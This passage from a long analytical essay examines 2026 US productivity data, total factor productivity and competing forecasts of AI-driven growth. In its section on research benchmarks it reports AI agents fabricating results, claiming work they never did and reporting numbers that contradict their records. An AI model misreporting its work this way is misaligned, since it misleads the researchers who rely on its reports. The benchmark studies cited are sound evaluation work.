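TFP also rises when firms use their workers and equipment more intensively. Suppose a bakery gets a rush of orders, so it runs its ovens for twelve hours a day instead of eight and its staff skip their breaks. It sells more bread per oven and per paid hour without finding a better way to bake. The San Francisco Fed therefore estimates changes in this intensity, which economists call *utilization*, and subtracts them from TFP growth. No agency records how hard people work, so economists infer it, mainly from hours per employee. The adjusted series is closer to a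 measure of technology, but the quarterly data are too limited for some other corrections, such as one for imperfect competition between firms.

The adjustment made a large difference in the year to mid-2026. Averaging the Fed's four quarterly figures gives this breakdown for US businesses:

| Source of growth in output per hour | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour and better-qualified labour | 0.9 |
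| Heavier use of workers and equipment | 1.5 |
| Adjusted TFP | −0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 |

If capital's weight is a third, capital accounts for nearly all of the 0.9 points. Heavier use contributed the most, and it can't keep rising indefinitely. Unadjusted TFP growth of 1.1 percent is the sum of the 1.5 and the −0.4.

The estimated increase in utilization is uncertain, so the fall in adjusted TFP doesn't show that American firms lost know-how. If utilization rose half as much as estimated, adjusted TFP rose by about 0.3 percent.

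### Labour productivity in late 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, then on 8 December revised the figure to 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020. Mutikani (2026) attributes the revision to an upgrade in the quarter's estimated economic growth, from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. A revision of 1.3 points in a month is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from a single quarter. Over the whole year, labour productivity rose 2.4 percent.

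Whether that is fast depends on the comparison. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) gives a figure of roughly 3 percent a year for the computer boom. The other rates in the table come from the Bureau.

| Period | Labour productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 1990s and early 2000s | About 3% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since late 2019 | 2.3% |
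| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity has grown faster than in the previous business cycle, but that cycle was unusually weak, and the current rate is almost exactly the postwar average. The current cycle also includes three years before ChatGPT appeared, which is one reason to doubt that AI explains much of the growth. Manufacturing has hardly shared in the improvement, with labour productivity growing by only 0.3 percent a year since late 2019 and falling slightly over the past year.

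The San Francisco Fed's August update of TFP ends in June, so it misses the strong third quarter. The Bureau's figures for the business sector allow a rough estimate. Output grew at an annual rate of 5.1 percent and hours fell by 0.2 percent. If capital kept growing by about 3 percent, TFP grew by about 4 percent before any adjustment for utilization. But the equally strong third quarter of 2025 now drops out of the yearly comparison, so its growth over the year would rise only from 1.1 to about 1.3 percent.

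### How AI investment can raise output per hour without raising TFP

Workers usually produce more per hour when they have more equipment. Economists call this increase in equipment per worker *capital deepening*. If a firm increases its capital by 9 percent while its staff work the same hours, and capital's weight is a third, its output should rise by 3 percent. Labour productivity then rises by 3 percent, but TFP stays the same because the extra equipment explains all the extra output.

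Data centres are an extreme case, with a lot of equipment and few workers. They belong to the information sector in US statistics, along with publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that the sector's output per worker rose 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.17 percent for the whole economy. The sector's growth had averaged 7.68 percent a year since 2010.

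The sector has only 1.8 percent of the jobs, but the St. Louis Fed's figures imply that each of its workers produces about four times as much as the average worker. It therefore accounts for about 7 percent of output, and its growth would contribute about one percentage point of the 2.17 percent, compared with about half a point at its usual pace. These estimates are approximate because inflation-adjusted figures for separate industries don't add up exactly to the national total. They still suggest that a small sector with a lot of new equipment could account for a noticeable part of the national figure. The St. Louis Fed thinks the surge may be an early sign of gains from AI, but output per worker can't be used to distinguish gains from better methods from gains due to more servers.

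The building boom may also be raising productivity through demand. The Federal Reserve's vice chair sees AI investment as pushing up demand now, with productivity gains to come later (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). When demand rises, firms use their existing staff and machines more heavily, as in the bakery. That raises output per hour until they hire or demand falls.

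In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) find that investment in software, computers and data centres has added meaningfully to US growth since 2025, but that imports offset much of that contribution in some quarters. A server made abroad counts as American investment but not as American output, and it adds to American capital once it is installed.

Productivity statistics can therefore count some technological progress as growth in capital. If a new chip does twice the work of the old one at the same price, statisticians who adjust for quality will count it as twice as much capital. The company that uses the chip shows capital deepening, while the TFP gain appears in the industry that makes it, which may be in another country. Soto and colleagues warn that statistics may divide AI's gains wrongly between capital deepening and TFP. They add that falling prices can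 distort measured output in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue.

If AI were already raising productivity widely, productivity should be growing faster in industries whose work suits AI than in others. Soto and colleagues compared industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity grows faster in the highly exposed group, which includes finance and professional services, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. This gap in growth therefore probably reflects older differences between the industries. A widening gap would be better evidence of an AI effect, though not proof.

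The national accounts have no entry for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, estimates AI's effect on productivity indirectly. In its main model, AI raises productivity, but this result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

### Has a period of high growth begun?

In May 2026 the San Francisco Fed tested whether the United States had entered a new era of high productivity growth. Its model assumes that the economy switches between long periods of high and low growth, and calculates the probability of each from historical data. The probability that the economy was in a high-growth period at the end of 2025 was 57 percent based on labour productivity, but 21 percent based on adjusted total factor productivity.

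Neither figure settles the question, and one quarter of data can't change either much. Suppose growth averages 1 percent in a low period and 2 percent in a high one, and quarterly figures scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 3 points. Growth of 3 percent in one quarter would then be only 1.18 times as likely in a high period as in a low one. An economist who had considered the two periods equally likely would raise the probability of a high one from 50 to 54 percent.

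The San Francisco Fed finds some reason for optimism in the 1990s, when labour productivity also grew faster than TFP from about mid-1996 and, in hindsight, a computer boom was under way. Its researchers reran their model using only data up to 1997 to see what it would have shown at the time. The probabilities based on both measures were rising, and labour productivity gave the more optimistic result, as it does today, but neither measure showed that a boom had begun.

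Economists in the 1990s had even less evidence than the rerun suggests, because it uses figures that agencies have since corrected. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, recalls that the data arriving in 1995 and 1996 showed no pickup in labour productivity. Later revisions showed that a pickup had begun before 1995. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, distrusted the official numbers because they didn't fit the surge in computer investment or what executives were telling him.

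He was right, but one success is a weak basis for a forecast. The San Francisco Fed compares the present with a period that became a boom. It doesn't count how often labour productivity has grown faster than TFP without a boom following. Without that count, we can't tell how much the resemblance should raise our expectations.

The analysis also stops at the end of 2025. Adjusted TFP fell at a rate of more than 2 percent in each of the first two quarters of 2026, which would cut the TFP-based probability from 21 to about 11 percent in the simplified model above. The strong third quarter would raise the probability based on labour productivity, so the two measures may differ even more than they did in May.

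### What businesses say about AI's part

Greenspan asked firms what they were doing, and researchers have now done the same for AI in several surveys. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that AI use among US firms was widespread but shallow. Executives said it had raised productivity and expected larger gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services. But the gains the researchers measured were smaller than those the executives perceived.

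Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, reports that the researchers, whose sample was around 750 executives, attributed the missing gains to a delay before they show up in output. That is possible, but the executives may also be overestimating the gains. METR's programmers thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and an executive who has just approved a large AI budget has even more reason to see a benefit.

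Baslandze and colleagues also found little capital deepening among firms that had adopted AI, because most rent it from providers. The new capital from the investment boom belongs mainly to the companies that run the data centres, while a law firm that pays for a chatbot records a business expense. If the chatbot made its lawyers much more productive, the gain should appear in the law firm's TFP, because the firm has little new capital to explain it.

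So far, such gains seem limited to a few uses. In March, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the whole economy, but gains of around 30 percent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. Companies have an obvious incentive to do so while investors are excited about AI.

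### Why steady progress needs ever more research

These surveys cover AI in ordinary business. AI could also raise TFP by helping researchers find new ideas for everyone to use. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats this separately from automating the production of goods. The research route is the one that matters for compressed progress.

Economists often describe it with a simple model, used by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*:

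growth rate of technology = research effort × research productivity

If research productivity stayed constant, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. But Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell sharply across a wide range of industries, products and firms while research effort grew. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

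Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation* quotes an estimate that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years. Research effort must then double every 13 years just to keep growth constant. At that rate, a one-time 1.22-fold speedup across all research would make up for less than four years of rising difficulty. Growth would then slow again unless AI kept improving or the number of researchers kept growing.

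Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the benchmark. Suppose a team of plant breeders raises a crop's yield from 10 tonnes to 11, and years later an equally large team raises it from 20 to 21. Both teams added one tonne, but that is 10 percent growth for the first and 5 percent for the second. Research productivity has halved by Bloom and colleagues' measure, but it hasn't changed if measured in tonnes added. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make compressed progress any easier to achieve, because the measurable version of the compressed-progress claim is also about percentage growth.

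A simple example shows how much research a compressed century would take. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, a century multiplies it by 1.01^100, or about 2.7. Suppose that the effort needed for each further percent rises with the cube of the level already reached. Research effort must then satisfy

effort (today = 1) = (growth rate ÷ 1 percent) × (technology level)³

An exponent of 3 is plausible. Halving every 13 years means falling by about 5.3 percent a year, so if technology grows by 1 to 2 percent a year, the exponent is between about 2.7 and 5.3.

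Fitting the century into a decade requires growth about ten times as fast:

| Years into the decade | Technology level | Research effort needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 45 |
| 10 | 2.7 | About 200 |

Even at the normal pace, research effort would have to grow about 20-fold over the century. In this version of the model, the difficulty of each step depends only on the level of technology, so the total research needed is the same at either speed, about 630 years of today's worldwide effort. Doing it in ten years would take an average of 63 times today's effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated a higher figure, about 600 times by the end, partly because they allow for duplicated work.

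The model treats research effort as a single quantity, but a field that depends on animal facilities would also need far more of them.

### How long a real acceleration could stay hidden

A smaller acceleration could begin long before anyone could see it in TFP. If AI permanently doubled TFP growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, economists would need to average many quarterly figures to notice, because those figures vary so much.

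If the quarterly growth rates have a standard deviation of 3 points and their errors are independent, the average of n quarters has a standard error of 3/√n. A common rule is to accept a change as real when it is at least two standard errors. For a change of one point, that gives

2 × 3/√n = 1, so n = 36

Thirty-six quarters is nine years. The standard deviation of 3 is a round assumption. The standard deviation for the four quarters to mid-2026 is about 2.2, but four quarters are too few for a good estimate, so the table includes both values.

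| TFP growth rises from 1% to | Quarters needed if the standard deviation is 3 | If it is 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 900 | 484 |
| 2% | 36 | 20 |
| 3% | 9 | 5 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |

The top row is roughly the effect of a 1.22-fold speedup across all research. That effect would take more than a century to detect, even with the lower figure. The bottom row is close to compressed progress, which would be obvious within a few months of reaching the economy.

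After 36 quarters, the chance of detecting a doubling is still only about 50 percent, because the measured average will fall below the threshold about half the time. An 80 percent chance would take about 73 quarters, or 18 years. The calculation assumes that economists know the old growth rate was exactly 1 percent, which understates the difficulty. But some errors reverse themselves in the next quarter, which would make averages stabilize sooner.

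The same reasoning applies to the 0.4 percent fall in TFP in the year to mid-2026. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of four quarters has a standard error of 1.5 points, so underlying growth could plausibly have been anywhere from −3.4 to 2.6 percent. The data therefore don't rule out that TFP growth had already doubled to 2 percent, but they don't provide evidence that it had.

Poleg plots a five-year average of the series in *Total factor productivity, utilization-adjusted* and finds no sustained acceleration in the AI era. But that average includes many quarters from before AI agents were in use, so it would understate a recent acceleration. Two and a half years after a sudden doubling, it would show only half of the increase.

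### The wait between discovery and use

The autumn's discoveries couldn't have affected TFP figures that end in June 2026, and most of them may never affect TFP. Those that do will first have to become products that firms learn to use.

Daly counts nearly 100 years from Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry's discoveries in electricity, in the 1820s to 1840s, to the strong productivity growth of 1920 to 1940. Commercial electric lighting began in 1879. At first, factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor often kept the same layout, and the gains were modest. From the 1900s, some began giving each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft driven by one engine, but they had to redesign the factory and retrain the staff.

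Daly thinks many firms are still fitting AI into their existing processes. Banks, for example, use it to review loan documents and check finished applications, which saves time and money, but the process of making a loan stays much the same and the business isn't transformed.

We can't infer from electricity how long AI will take to raise productivity. AI has had about as long as electricity needed if we count from the first work on neural networks in the 1940s and 1950s, but only four years if we count from ChatGPT's release in 2022. Firms already own the computers and internet connections that AI needs, whereas electricity required building a power grid. There are therefore good reasons to expect a shorter delay, but we can't use the history to set a date by which a lack of gains would count against AI.

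Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but they note that its contribution to growth depends on how quickly this happens, and that revolutionary technologies have historically taken a long time to integrate. A 20 percent gain in productivity from AI would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth if it took a decade, but less than half a point if it took forty years.

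### Why productivity might fall before it rises

Investment in a new technology can also lower measured productivity at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and the later rise the *productivity J-curve*.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units of output a year. It assigns five of them to reorganise its work around AI. They write new procedures, train colleagues and clean up old data. This work may be valuable, but the firm can't sell it and statisticians mostly don't count it as output. They see 100 people producing 95 units, so productivity appears to have fallen by 5 percent.

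Once the reorganisation is finished, all 100 people return to normal work and produce 110 units. Measured productivity rises 16 percent from its level during the project, although output is only 10 percent higher than before the project began. The statistics therefore understate the firm's progress during the reorganisation and overstate it afterwards.

The J-curve could help explain why a boom in AI investment has come with weak TFP. But it lowers measured growth only while uncounted investment is rising as a share of the economy's output. If that share goes from 1 to 2 percent in a year, measured growth is about one percentage point too low that year. If it then stays at 2 percent, later growth rates are roughly correct. To mask an extra point of TFP growth every year for five years, the share would have to rise by about five percentage points.

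That is hard to reconcile with what executives report. Firms that use AI only lightly, and rent it from someone else, are unlikely to be spending nearly that much on reorganising around it. The J-curve may matter more later if firms start to redesign their work, and productivity could then look weak just as firms begin to use AI seriously. An annual survey of the staff hours firms spend on such redesign would show whether the hidden investment is large enough to matter.

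## How optimists and sceptics read the same data

Long delays, uncounted investment and noisy statistics could all be hiding an effect of AI on TFP, or the effect may be small. People who expect compressed progress and people who doubt it mostly accept the same figures. By late 2026 most on both sides also agreed that AI models were improving very quickly, but they disagreed about what follows from that.

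### Who expects what

Amodei still expects the acceleration to come soon. Early in 2026 he thought "powerful AI" was one or two years away, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*. He also says AI could raise economic growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote higher forecasts from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports that Demis Hassabis regularly predicts AI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution in a tenth of the time.

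Optimists rely mainly on trends in what AI can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, start from the falling cost of running models and the growing supply of chips. OpenAI's account of its research is more cautious than the boldest forecasts. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI says people are "still central to AI development".

Among the sceptics, Kapoor and Narayanan call AI a "normal technology", a category in which they also put electricity and the internet. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect models to keep improving quickly, but human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They link to Amodei's essay as an example of a view that "often ignores" such bottlenecks,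 which is unfair because he spends much of the essay on them.

Economists disagree with each other almost as much as with the AI companies. In June 2026, Daron Acemoglu's estimate was that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.55 percent over a decade (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). Three months later, another Nobel laureate, Philippe Aghion, said AI could add about 1.08 percentage points to productivity growth every year for ten years (Sina 2026, *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点*).

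Moll and Imas recommend asking how rich people will be, because growth rates are hard to picture. The last column of the table shows this, assuming the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Size of the economy after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2% growth a year | 1.22 |
| Acemoglu | TFP 0.55% higher after ten years | 1.23 |
| Aghion | 1.08 points a year added to productivity growth | 1.35 |
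| Moll and Imas | 4–5% growth a year as a reasonable baseline | 1.5–1.6 |
| Amodei | 10–15% growth a year | 2.6–4.0 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% growth a year or more | 14 or more |
| Douglas | "Economic doublings" in the 2030s | About 1,000, if the economy doubles every year |

Acemoglu and Aghion differ more in their inputs than in their method. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares papers they released in 2024 (Aghion's with Simon Bunel) and finds that both used the same formula, which multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. To illustrate with invented inputs, if AI affects 4 percent of the work and saves 14 percent of its cost, total factor productivity rises by about 0.6 percent. If the inputs are 40 percent and 27 percent, it rises by about 11 percent.

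Acemoglu's formula counts savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out new products such as a vaccine or a better battery. One could accept his figure for offices and still expect a boom in science.

In an essay that 虎嗅网 published in Chinese translation, Charles Jones describes two futures he considers plausible, one in which AI greatly accelerates growth and one in which business continues as usual. He expects the outcome to fall somewhere between them. Over several decades, growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually takes over nearly every task that holds the economy back. Since 30 June 2026, Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic. The company approached him after the essay was in proofs, so the job can't have shaped its argument.

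### Trials, and whether the trend matters more than today's effect

The best figures from programming trials in early 2026 were speedups of about 1.0 to 1.3 times. Sceptics consider these the most careful measurements available. They think enthusiasm inside AI companies is weak evidence, because programmers in an earlier trial felt faster when AI was slowing them down. Optimists argue that the trials tested tools that are now out of date and missed the tasks on which AI helped most.

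The choice between these readings depends on how the speedup will grow. Suppose it is 1.2 today, a gain of 0.2. If the gain doubles every year, the speedup reaches 7.4 after five years, but if the gain increases by 0.2 every year, it reaches 2.2. A trial that finds a speedup of 1.2 today can't show which will happen, and the trials so far are too few and too imprecise to show how the speedup is changing over time.

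Optimists therefore look at trends in ability, which in mathematics have been a better guide than present effects. In July 2025 Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician and careful critic of AI hype, asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison 2025). He listed likely obstacles, including long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data, but added that some of them might soon disappear. According to Anthropic's account, which METR reproduces, Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026 after an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked it to "take a real stab" at it.

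People who extrapolate can also overshoot badly. METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August 2026 that the year would end with at least a million proven conjectures and solved problems. OpenAI's historic release in October contained results on 372 problems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want to know when AI will be able to replace researchers. Trends in ability are the right evidence for that, but much weaker evidence of what people will gain from AI. Moll and Imas accept that a "capabilities explosion" is already happening but still think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suspect that people in AI extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy. This is plausible, since few industries can adopt a new model the day it is released, as a software company can.

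### Mathematics, and whether success will spread

Optimists see AI's solutions to famous problems as a preview. According to the description of a July 2026 podcast episode, Web Directions' *Grant Sanderson*, mathematics is showing "what AI progress in other fields will look like". Sceptics answer that mathematics is a field where people can check a proposed result quickly and at low cost. On measurement, METR similarly argues that peers judge most physicists, chemists and biologists on the quality of their work, and that no single number can replace that judgement.

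If AI succeeded because its answers were easy to check, it should do well on any problem that comes with a score, in any science, and badly on problems without one. Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 fit this prediction closely.

Xuan (2026), in *REE*, gave agents 100 research problems from 23 scientific domains. Each agent received a working solution and had up to 12 hours to improve it, and the benchmark scored the result against an established expert solution. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 percent of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81 percent. On average, they overtook the expert solution within two hours.

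*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested agents on a less defined task. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for follow-ups to their own work, and the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its records.

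A smaller test shows more clearly what goes wrong. Kapoor's team gave an AI system the research questions behind two new machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each, and asked the papers' original authors to judge the results. The results scored 2 and 1 out of 6, according to a Nature news story reprinted by 虎嗅网. The system handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments, wrote a convincing literature review and caught some of its own fabrications. But it committed to a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when its method failed, reviewed its own work too leniently and left much of its time and computing power unused.

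Kapoor and colleagues conclude that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their tests show a wide gap, but the team has published only its first round of results, so they don't show that the gap is growing. The team's system used Claude Opus 4.8, an older model than the one that did so well on Xuan's benchmark. Some researchers also told Nature that tighter controls around the model would fix part of the problem. An optimist can also point out that invented results are fairly easy to catch. If Welleck's team could detect them by comparing a paper with the agent's records, a developer could train agents not to produce them.

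Xuan's results also weaken the idea that AI will succeed in only a few fields. The problems covered five broad areas of science, so success seems to depend on the kind of problem rather than on whether the field is mathematics. An agent may be able to improve a biologist's method for counting cells overnight, but nothing can score her choice of which disease to study. The agents mostly adapted or combined established methods. Much useful human research does the same, but Amodei's forecast depends on discoveries like CRISPR, not on better scores on known problems.

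### Algorithm records, and why many discoveries can leave a flat line

In August METR found no clear acceleration in seven series of algorithm records. This puzzled its researchers because in January Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported beating the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, using a simple model and very little money. If records were that easy to beat, they should have been improving faster everywhere.

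Optimists think that companies keep their best algorithms secret and that few people have spent much money on the public ones. The exponent for matrix multiplication supports this view, because it barely changed for decades and then fell sharply in October. Sceptics think that AI finds many small improvements of a kind people would have found anyway. Which reading is right depends on whether a record that hasn't improved shows that AI can't do better or only that nobody has tried hard enough.

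A Google DeepMind result shows that AI can make real discoveries with little effect on overall speed. In May 2025 the company announced that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up an important piece of the code for training Gemini by 23 percent. This cut total training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the code had taken up about 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Doubling the speed of training would take dozens of such discoveries, spread over most of the process.

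Larger ideas could do more, but agents seem to be worse at finding them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This was a high bar, because the human idea had already succeeded and most human attempts at a new technique fail too. The test also used only one technique, so another could easily give a different result.

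### Whether the last human steps will go

Jones puts the most weight on the work AI leaves to people. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He also gives the example of software, which makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. An infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

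Jones bases his view of the future partly on past automation. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, a machine's advantage over a person doubles in about 24 years. The main benefit of automating a task comes from handing it to a machine that improves quickly, so that benefit takes time to build up.

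Critics cite very different results from this work. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a result in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion is detectable only after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026) cites the fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, and still finds it too slow. He expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will happen earlier.

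Jones's limit of 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of work automated, shows why timing matters so much. Suppose AI takes over another tenth of the work every year:

| Year | Share of work automated | Most that output can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 50% | 2 times |
| 8 | 80% | 5 times |
| 9 | 90% | 10 times |

Half of the work is automated after five years, but output has at most doubled. Most of the gain comes at the end. Optimists and sceptics should therefore both expect modest effects in 2026, and those effects can't show whether the last tenth of the work will take one year or fifty to automate.

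Jones and Tonetti fit their model to decades in which engineers had to design a machine for each job. Optimists object that an AI able to learn any cognitive task would remove many weak links at once, which never happened in those decades. The objection is fair, but it assumes that AI will be able to learn any cognitive task, which is the point in dispute. At OpenAI, agents have taken on more of nearly every kind of work, yet high-level planning remains a tiny part of what they do.

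The weak-link argument is stronger for the economy than for science. An economy can't do without its slow sectors, because people will always want some of what they produce, but a single scientific field can automate almost all the steps that people do, as has nearly happened in the formalization of known proofs. If enough fields do the same, MacAskill and Moorhouse could be right about a century of intellectual progress while Jones is right about economic growth.

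### Flat TFP, and how long an optimist may wait

Adjusted total factor productivity fell slightly in the year to mid-2026, and how to interpret this depends on how long discoveries take to reach the economy. Optimists say it takes years. Sceptics say that no acceleration has reached the economy so far and that past technologies give little reason to expect one within a decade.

The hardest question for optimists is which measure, if it stayed flat, they would accept as evidence against their view. If the number of papers doesn't increase, they can say that scientists may be putting more into each one. If new medicines don't arrive, they can say that the trials are still running, and if total factor productivity doesn't rise, that firms are still reorganising. Each explanation is reasonable, but if optimists always have one available, no data can count against their view.

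The optimists' best reply is that if AI's effects are delayed, they should appear in a particular order. Tasks should speed up before projects, and discoveries should increase before productivity does. The evidence so far roughly fits this order, since AI research and mathematics have moved first and total factor productivity has not moved. But Jones's weak-link view predicts the same order, so the evidence is consistent with the optimists' view without favouring it over his.

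Optimists can also say that the predicted acceleration isn't due yet, because both versions of compressed progress count from the arrival of an AI that can do nearly all of a researcher's cognitive work. But Amodei estimated that such an AI would arrive within one or two years, which means by early 2028. After that, he would have to say either that it exists and the decade of compressed progress has begun, or that he was wrong about when it would arrive.

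Long delays also weaken the optimists' claim. If a discovery takes twenty years to affect productivity, a decade of AI research can't produce a century of measured TFP growth within that decade. An optimist who relies on such a delay can keep the claim about discoveries but has to give up the one about TFP. Moll and Imas cite delays as a reason to doubt rapid growth, predicting that AI will affect GDP with "long and variable lags".

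How long a new AI ability takes to have economic effects depends partly on institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that people must first build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat these limits as fixed. They respond to the claim that clinical trials will hold up AI-designed drugs by asking whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators might change. They criticise both optimists and sceptics for not asking such questions.

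There isn't much evidence yet that institutions will adapt quickly. Kapoor and colleagues mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Governments can move fast to stop something. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled them for every customer (Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*). Redesigning a drug trial requires many more people to agree. But neither side has measured how fast institutions change when the reward is very large, as an optimist would expect it to be with AI.

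### From "no discoveries" to "not important ones"

Optimists can reasonably ask, in turn, whether any result would satisfy sceptics. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that LLMs had memorised nearly every known fact and yet, as far as he knew, hadn't made "a single new discovery". By the end of 2026 they had made hundreds. Sceptics now object that AI solves old problems, that nobody understands the proofs, or that solving problems was never the point.

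Part of the answer is that different people hold these views. Patel was asking a question, and the Fields medallists who now object to counting solved problems weren't the ones who said AI couldn't solve any. In July 2025, before the wave of AI proofs, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguished between producing papers and making progress. Acemoglu's and Jones's forecasts never depended on a lack of discoveries.

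The charge is fair when a standard appears only after AI has met the previous one, or when human work would fail it too. According to Mint Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026), Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of Erdős problems, called a set of OpenAI's proofs "big news" but rejected talk of replacing mathematicians because the system had drawn on more than a century of theory. Human mathematicians draw on that theory too, so their work would fail the same test. Timothy Gowers judged an earlier AI proof by the standard used for human work and said he would recommend it to a top journal without hesitation.

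A bet avoids the problem because both sides have to agree on the standard in advance. Moll and Imas have bet that US economic growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win and still be wrong about double-digit growth, for example if growth reached 12 percent in 2032.

### Between the camps, and who has moved

In March 2025, Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that matched the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts. He gave odds of 3 to 1, which make sense only for someone at least 75 percent sure of winning. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him in February 2026 as saying he now expects to lose. He had changed his forecasts gradually over the previous year, months before the biggest results arrived.

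Acemoglu has changed his view less. He told The Washington Post that there had been "an acceleration" in AI models around the start of 2026, especially in coding and simple cognitive tasks (MIT News). But in May he said his 2024 view of AI's economic effects hadn't changed much (Digital Today). These statements are consistent because his forecast depends on how much of the economy's work AI takes over as well as on how good the models are.

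Acemoglu has since added a different argument. In an October exchange collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he agrees that AI is potentially transformative but fears that companies are building "distorted intelligence". He suspects that models trained to pursue imperfect targets become more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them. Joshua Gans, also an economist, replies that a system can be both distorted and superintelligent. If Acemoglu is right, failures like the invented results in Welleck's test would get worse as agents take on harder scientific projects. Repeating that test with stronger models would show whether they do.

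In November 2025, supporters of the "normal technology" view wrote a joint essay with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), they agreed that AI could have an economic impact comparable to the internet's while still failing at some routine tasks through 2029.

Argument alone has rarely brought optimists and sceptics closer to agreement. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 experienced forecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The forecasters' median was 5 percent and the experts' was 25 percent. The organisers rewarded participants for explaining their reasoning and for predicting the other group's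 answers. By the end, the experts' median was still 25 percent and the forecasters' had fallen to 2.5 percent. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to state the other side's case, and their forecasts didn't converge either.

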